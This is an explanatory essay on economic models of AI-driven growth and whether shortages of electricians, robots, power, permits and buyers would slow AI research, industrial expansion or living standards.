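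People still earn wages in this world. If the computing needed to replace an hour of a plumber's work could earn $60 elsewhere, that hour is worth up to $60. But this limit doesn't rise as the economy grows, so labour's share of income falls towards zero.

Plumbing fits the first premise less easily than accounting does. Restrepo includes physical work by defining "computing" to cover the energy that computers use to control machines. That makes the second premise a much stronger assumption, because the number of robots would have to keep growing as well as the number of chips. Restrepo also argues that enough computing could make up for the lack of a human touch in care work, and asks whether anyone would deny a sick child better treatment because it lacked that touch. This argument is persuasive for diagnosis, but less so for a visit to a lonely parent.

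Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, changes the first premise so that no amount of computing can automate some essential physical tasks. Labour then keeps a constant share of income. That result also depends on an elasticity of exactly one between cognitive and physical work. With equal weights, output is

$$Y=\sqrt{X_c X_p}$$

where $X_c$ is cognitive work and $X_p$ is physical work. A hundredfold increase in cognitive work raises output tenfold even if nobody hires another electrician, and there is no upper limit. With $\sigma$ at 0.3, the same hundredfold increase would raise output by only about 35 percent. Bara's physical workers therefore slow growth without stopping it.

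Bara's numerical example drops the assumption that some tasks are impossible to automate. In it, physical work needs ten million times as much computing as cognitive work, and computing grows by 22 percent a year, so AI automates physical work about 80 years after cognitive work. If computing doubled every year instead, the delay would be 23 years. Both figures assume that computing is the constraint on robots, and leave out the time it takes to build them.

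GATE, a model that the research group Epoch AI published in 2025, links automation more directly to computing. As developers spend more on chips and improve their algorithms, AI can do a larger share of tasks, until it reaches a threshold where it can do them all. Tasks are complements, as in Jones and Tonetti's model, but investors anticipate the payoff and invest heavily in computing. Growth can then become explosive, which economists in this debate usually define as 30 percent a year or more. GATE does not treat physical tasks as a separate obstacle, so in the model, enough computing leads to a robot that can do a plumber's job just as it leads to a better chatbot.

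| Model | Assumption that matters most | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aghion, Jones and Jones | Whether AI automates all production and research | Explosive growth is possible if it does; otherwise bottlenecks can limit growth |
| Jones and Tonetti | $\sigma$ of 0.3, and automation at a rate taken from the past | Decades of slow acceleration, or an explosion within 40 years at the computer industry's pace |
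| Restrepo | A finite amount of computing can do any task, and computing grows without limit | Output grows as fast as computing, and labour's share of income falls to zero |
| Bara | Some essential physical tasks always need people, with an elasticity of one | Growth is slower but has no ceiling, and labour keeps a constant share |
| GATE | Enough computing automates every task, including physical ones | Growth can become explosive |

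## Does a fast takeoff depend on these occupations?

Those growth models all concern total output, but people also use "takeoff" for a rapid acceleration in AI research, as AI systems help design better ones, or in industry, as machines build more machines. Different occupations could slow each kind:

| Kind of takeoff | What speeds up | Human work most likely to slow it |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | Discovery of better AI | Building data centres and power supplies, unless better software makes up for scarce hardware |
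| Industry | Output of machines, materials and energy | Construction, installation and repair |
| GDP and living standards | Everything people buy | Care, teaching, house repairs and other services |

One kind of fast takeoff can happen without the others. The economists Trammell and Korinek conclude that growth would rise dramatically if machines did all production work, because they could then build copies of themselves. Automating research alone might not be enough to cause such a rise.

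### Electricians and AI research

AI research needs almost no plumbers or carers directly, but it runs on computers that people have to house, wire and cool. Fortune (2026) puts this year's planned investment by Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle at about $700 billion, up from $400 billion last year. Much of it will go on chips and data centres.

In some places this has made electricians scarce. Voltgrid News' *Data Center Labor Shortage* (2026) cites a CNBC report from Abilene, Texas, in which one master electrician said that data centres pay at least triple what he can offer and that a local company lost 42 workers in a day. Oxford Economics' *US data centre construction boom drives cost pressures* cites reports that specialised workers can double their wages by moving to data centres.

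A national survey of contractors also points to a shortage, concentrated in certain trades and places. In the Associated General Contractors of America's *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis* (2026), 81 percent of firms with openings for electricians had trouble filling them. Firms that work on data centres said their most common difficulty was the availability of workers or subcontractors. Across all types of construction, 42 percent of firms said that a lack of workers had delayed projects, down from 45 percent a year earlier, and 29 percent blamed electrical equipment. But more firms had cut staff over the year than had added staff.

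Many data centres are late, but it is hard to say how much of the delay is due to a shortage of tradespeople. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction sites* (2026) describes satellite images that suggested delays of more than three months at large American projects. Construction executives said the sites lacked electricians and pipe fitters, while OpenAI, Oracle and their partner SB Energy said their projects were on schedule. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed this year* (2026) reports that analysts at Sightline Climate expected 30 to 50 percent of the large data centres due in 2026 to be late, and mainly blamed power supply, equipment shortages and local opposition. A CNBC report didn't identify any project that a lack of workers had delayed by a specific number of months. The shortage of tradespeople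 has probably delayed some projects, but power looks like the bigger obstacle, since a grid connection typically takes one or two years.

Data centre developers can also outbid other builders. As an invented example, suppose a data centre costs $10 billion, including $6 billion for chips that lose their value over five years and $200 million for electricians. Tripling the electricians' pay would add $400 million, or 4 percent. Leaving the chips idle would cost $100 million a month, so the higher pay is worthwhile if it brings the opening forward by more than four months. Few people building a house could match that pay. In Abilene, homebuilders are already competing with data centre developers for the same workers, so the shortage may delay houses more than it delays AI.

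Computing capacity has kept growing quickly despite the shortages. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for power capacity has doubled every ten months. These rates imply that computing per megawatt grew about 40 percent a year, so each hour of an electrician's work also supported more computing.

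The trades could become a tighter limit if data-centre construction kept doubling. A model from Associated Builders and Contractors, another trade group, implies that each extra $1 billion of construction spending supports about 3,450 jobs. At that ratio, $100 billion of data-centre construction would employ 345,000 people, about 3 percent of American construction workers. After four more doublings, it would employ 5.5 million, or nearly half of today's construction workforce. Builders would have to automate much of the work or train millions of people before then.

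### When better software replaces hardware

Companies can also get more AI research from the chips they already have. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. If it could, a shortage of electricians would not prevent that acceleration.

In Tadepalli's model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research it does with a given amount of computing. Both have to improve quickly for a fast takeoff. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do hold back the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, so each gets less computing.

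New ideas also become harder to find. Tadepalli therefore compares the growth of efficiency with the growth of research effort:

$$r_E=\frac{\text{growth of efficiency}}{\text{growth of research effort}}=\frac{0.92}{0.86}\approx 1.07$$

Both numbers are yearly logarithmic growth rates. When their ratio is above 1, each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles efficiency, which supplies more than enough AI labour to do the research for the next doubling. Ten doublings of research would eventually make progress about 60 percent faster if the ratio is 1.07, and about three-quarters slower if it is 0.8. The corresponding ratio for capability is 3.45, so efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle.

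Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence. Progress kept accelerating in 49 percent of the runs. Tadepalli warns that the data are too noisy to treat this figure as a probability. Estimates of how fast efficiency is improving differ by a factor of ten, and this input accounts for nearly half of the uncertainty.

The model covers only the computing that runs AI researchers, not the computing they need to train new systems and test their ideas. If experiments turn out to be the bottleneck, even this kind of takeoff would have to wait for new data centres and the people who wire them.

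### An industry that builds itself

Damon Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) considers what would happen if AI could do all human work, using robots for the physical part. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, starts with the US government's input-output tables, which record what about 400 industries buy from one another. He adds data on how much equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out, then calculates how quickly the whole system could grow if it reinvested everything it made.

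A version with a single product shows how this works. Suppose that each dollar of yearly output uses up $a$ dollars of materials and needs $k$ dollars of equipment, and that a fraction $\delta$ of the equipment wears out each year. If all the remaining output becomes new equipment, the growth rate is

$$g=\frac{1-a}{k}-\delta$$

With $a$ at 0.5, $k$ at 0.7 and $\delta$ at 0.1 (invented figures), $g$ is 0.61 and output doubles every 1.1 years. Binder's full calculation gives the same result for an economy with free labour and today's production methods. The table shows how the doubling time changes as he adds other costs:

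| Costs included | Doubling time, machines used as now | Doubling time, plants running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and fuel | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Construction and delivery delays | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume most of what it makes, and because extra factories would have no workers. A switch to solar power with batteries, or to nuclear power, would also slow the expansion. Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that the solar estimate includes only four hours of battery storage, too little for a reliable supply.

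The calculation assumes 2017 technology, so it could also underestimate growth. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds faster growth once firms stop paying for buildings and services that only human workers need.

The fastest-growing economy would have hardly any waiters, carers or teachers, because factories that build more factories don't need them. These are the kinds of occupations people usually mention when they doubt that AI can replace everyone. Machinery would rise from 1.1 to 17.1 percent of output, and construction from 4.7 to 19.5 percent, making construction the largest sector. The forecast therefore depends heavily on construction, whose measured productivity has fallen for fifty years. Binder responds that factories and power plants are simpler and easier to standardise than houses, and that builders usually put them on flat, accessible land.

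He also used O\*NET to estimate what people in the necessary occupations spend their time on:

| Type of work | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Unneeded after automation, or possible remotely | Just over half |
| Operating vehicles and machines | 6% |
| Reading instruments and inspecting | 8% |
| Manual work in factories | About 16% |
| Manual work outdoors, including construction | About 11% |
| Manual maintenance, repair and installation | About 6% |

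On this breakdown, only a third of the work needs hands, and half of that takes place in factories, where engineers can arrange everything to suit a machine. The work most like a plumber's makes up about 6 percent of the total. These categories are broad, and Binder did not check each task against what robots can do. He guesses that a few percent of the tasks would be beyond today's machines even with human-level AI in control.

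If only a few tasks still need people, they may not limit growth at first. Binder's essay *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) points out that if people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. That would take a little over four years if output doubled every year.

But the argument assumes that everyone who loses other work can do the remaining task. In an industry with 100 workers, of whom 6 repair machines, output can grow almost 17-fold if the other 94 can learn to repair machines too. If none of them can, output can't grow at all until each repair takes less time or machines break down less often. How fast output grows therefore depends heavily on how quickly people can learn the trade.

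### How fast could robots multiply?

Robot makers are still far from the necessary scale. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, shipped a little over 5,000 humanoids in 2025. Figure and 1X have each opened factories that could make about 10,000 a year and plan to expand them to 100,000. Tesla has talked of making a million a year, but it did not produce the thousands of robots it promised for 2025.

Suppose the world now makes 20,000 humanoids a year and doubles that number every year. Production would pass 1 million a year after about six years and 10 million after nine. Output of established types of robot has doubled every 10 to 16 months. At those rates, production would reach 10 million a year after seven and a half to twelve years. The United States has 12 million construction workers, so even the fastest of these rates would leave most physical work to people until well into the 2030s.

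Production could grow faster if the robots were clearly worth buying. Humanoids use mostly the same kinds of parts as cars, and carmakers already make tens of millions of vehicles a year. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of people earning $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. This assumes that the robot is as fast as a person and needs no supervisor, which isn't true of any current robot. A robot that worked at half speed for eight hours a day would take 250 working days to pay for itself, which would still make it a good investment. In Binder's model, a fully automated economy has tens of millions of robots within a few years.

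The robots would need electricity, which takes longer to expand. Machinery output could double within months because it starts so small, but Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again. Investors would bid against everyone else for equipment and construction workers, so he expects physical goods to become more expensive at first and thinks factory employment might rise. Electricians' pay might rise sharply, much as in Abilene, before robots began to replace them.

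### People directed by AI

While robots are scarce, AI could direct people. A beginner wearing a camera and an earpiece could install a pump while software watched, named the next part and pointed out mistakes. *The Industrial Explosion*, an article by Davidson and Hadshar (2025) for the research organisation Forethought, describes this as the first of three stages of industrial growth. They argue that AI-directed workers could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second stage, robot factories would copy themselves about once a year. In the third, nanotechnology might eventually allow much faster growth.

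Their estimate for robot factories is close to Binder's. The agreement makes the arithmetic more credible, but both estimates assume AI that can do all cognitive work and robots that can do nearly all the rest, so it is little evidence of whether such machines will exist.

The tenfold gain from directing people is harder to believe. Better instructions would help, since half of the contractors surveyed by the Associated General Contractors of America said applicants lacked the skills, certificates or licences they needed. But 42 percent said new hires failed to turn up or soon quit. Contractors blamed early departures mostly on mistaken expectations of the job, followed by its physical demands and the travel. Instructions through an earpiece wouldn't reduce those demands or the travel.

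A smaller gain could still matter. Suppose a data centre needs 1,000 electricians but can find only 500. If AI let 500 helpers do half the work under the electricians' supervision, the project could go ahead on time. Many licensing laws would allow this, though nobody has yet shown it working on a large construction site.

### Repairs, permits and buyers

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examined nine arguments against explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks. The arguments about building and repair seem to apply differently to an industry that builds itself than to the economy as a whole.

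Repair may well be the last physical work that robots learn. Even so, in an industry that doubled every year, half the equipment would be less than a year old and seven-eighths less than three years old. Owners could also replace a broken unit instead of mending it, and engineers could design new equipment with parts that robots can reach. But new designs often break down early, and the first new factories would depend on old power stations, railways and water pipes. Repair therefore looks like a bigger problem in the first few years of an industrial takeoff than later, unless the new machines prove unreliable.

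**Permits and land** could hold up the expansion for longer. Binder argues that if one state bans the robots, investors will build in the next, and that some country will always be tempted by the profits. Data centres are an early test of this argument. Latitude Media reports that politicians had proposed moratoriums in at least 10 states by February. Texas has attracted some of the largest projects, yet its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has since called for a statewide moratorium. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that only 50 to 60 percent of planned capacity will open in the next two years.

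So far, opposition has delayed and moved projects more than it has stopped the boom, which fits Binder's argument. But a factory complex that doubled every year would need ever more land, power lines and water, and neighbours could become harder to persuade. The kind of restriction would matter too, because developers can plan around a two-year wait for permits by applying two years ahead, but they can't plan around a state limit of ten large projects a year, which would prevent the industry from continuing to double there.

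Many countries have plenty of land. Davidson and Hadshar also doubt that natural resources would stop growth, since firms have usually overcome past shortages by using less or switching materials.

Someone also has to want these machines and pay for them before they earn anything. A $1 billion data centre in Kenya, planned by Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, stalled in May 2026 when talks broke down over government guarantees to pay for its capacity, according to MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises*. Investors would probably also ask who would pay for the output of a factory whose only customers were other robot factories.

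Binder replies that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. At one doubling a year, industry could grow tenfold in less than four years. Growth beyond that would need demand for something else, such as weapons, more computing or goods that nobody sells yet. Governments might provide much of that demand if they feared falling behind a rival. Without such a race, households would probably want to consume more of the output. Binder estimates that if half of output went to consumption, it would double every 20 months.

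### Why living standards would lag behind

Rapid growth in steel and robots would not raise living standards at the same rate. Services make up about two-thirds of American consumer spending, and goods would make up a smaller share of that spending as they became cheaper, as code does in Coey's example.

Suppose the output of goods doubles every year for five years, the supply of services stays the same, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. Living standards would rise by 20 percent in the first year, 11 percent in the second and 6 percent in the third. By the fifth year, the annual gain would be down to 1.5 percent. People would then have 32 times as many goods as at the start, and their living standards would be 48 percent higher.

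The supply of care, teaching and repairs would then matter more than another doubling of factory output. If people who had left factories and offices doubled the supply of services over the same five years, living standards would almost triple. Robots that cooked, cleaned and drove would also add to the supply of services. Binder expects robots to do this work, but thinks people may still want human babysitters and singers. He accepts that human services would become expensive relative to goods, and that this would not necessarily slow industry.

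GDP includes new machines as well as what households buy, so it could boom while families noticed little change in their living standards if most of the output went into building more factories. Binder declines to forecast GDP because prices would change so much that the figure would mean little.

Physical output would still matter for military power. If two countries' industries were doubling every year and one had started two years earlier, that country could make four times as many drones and shells, even if its nursing homes were still short of staff.
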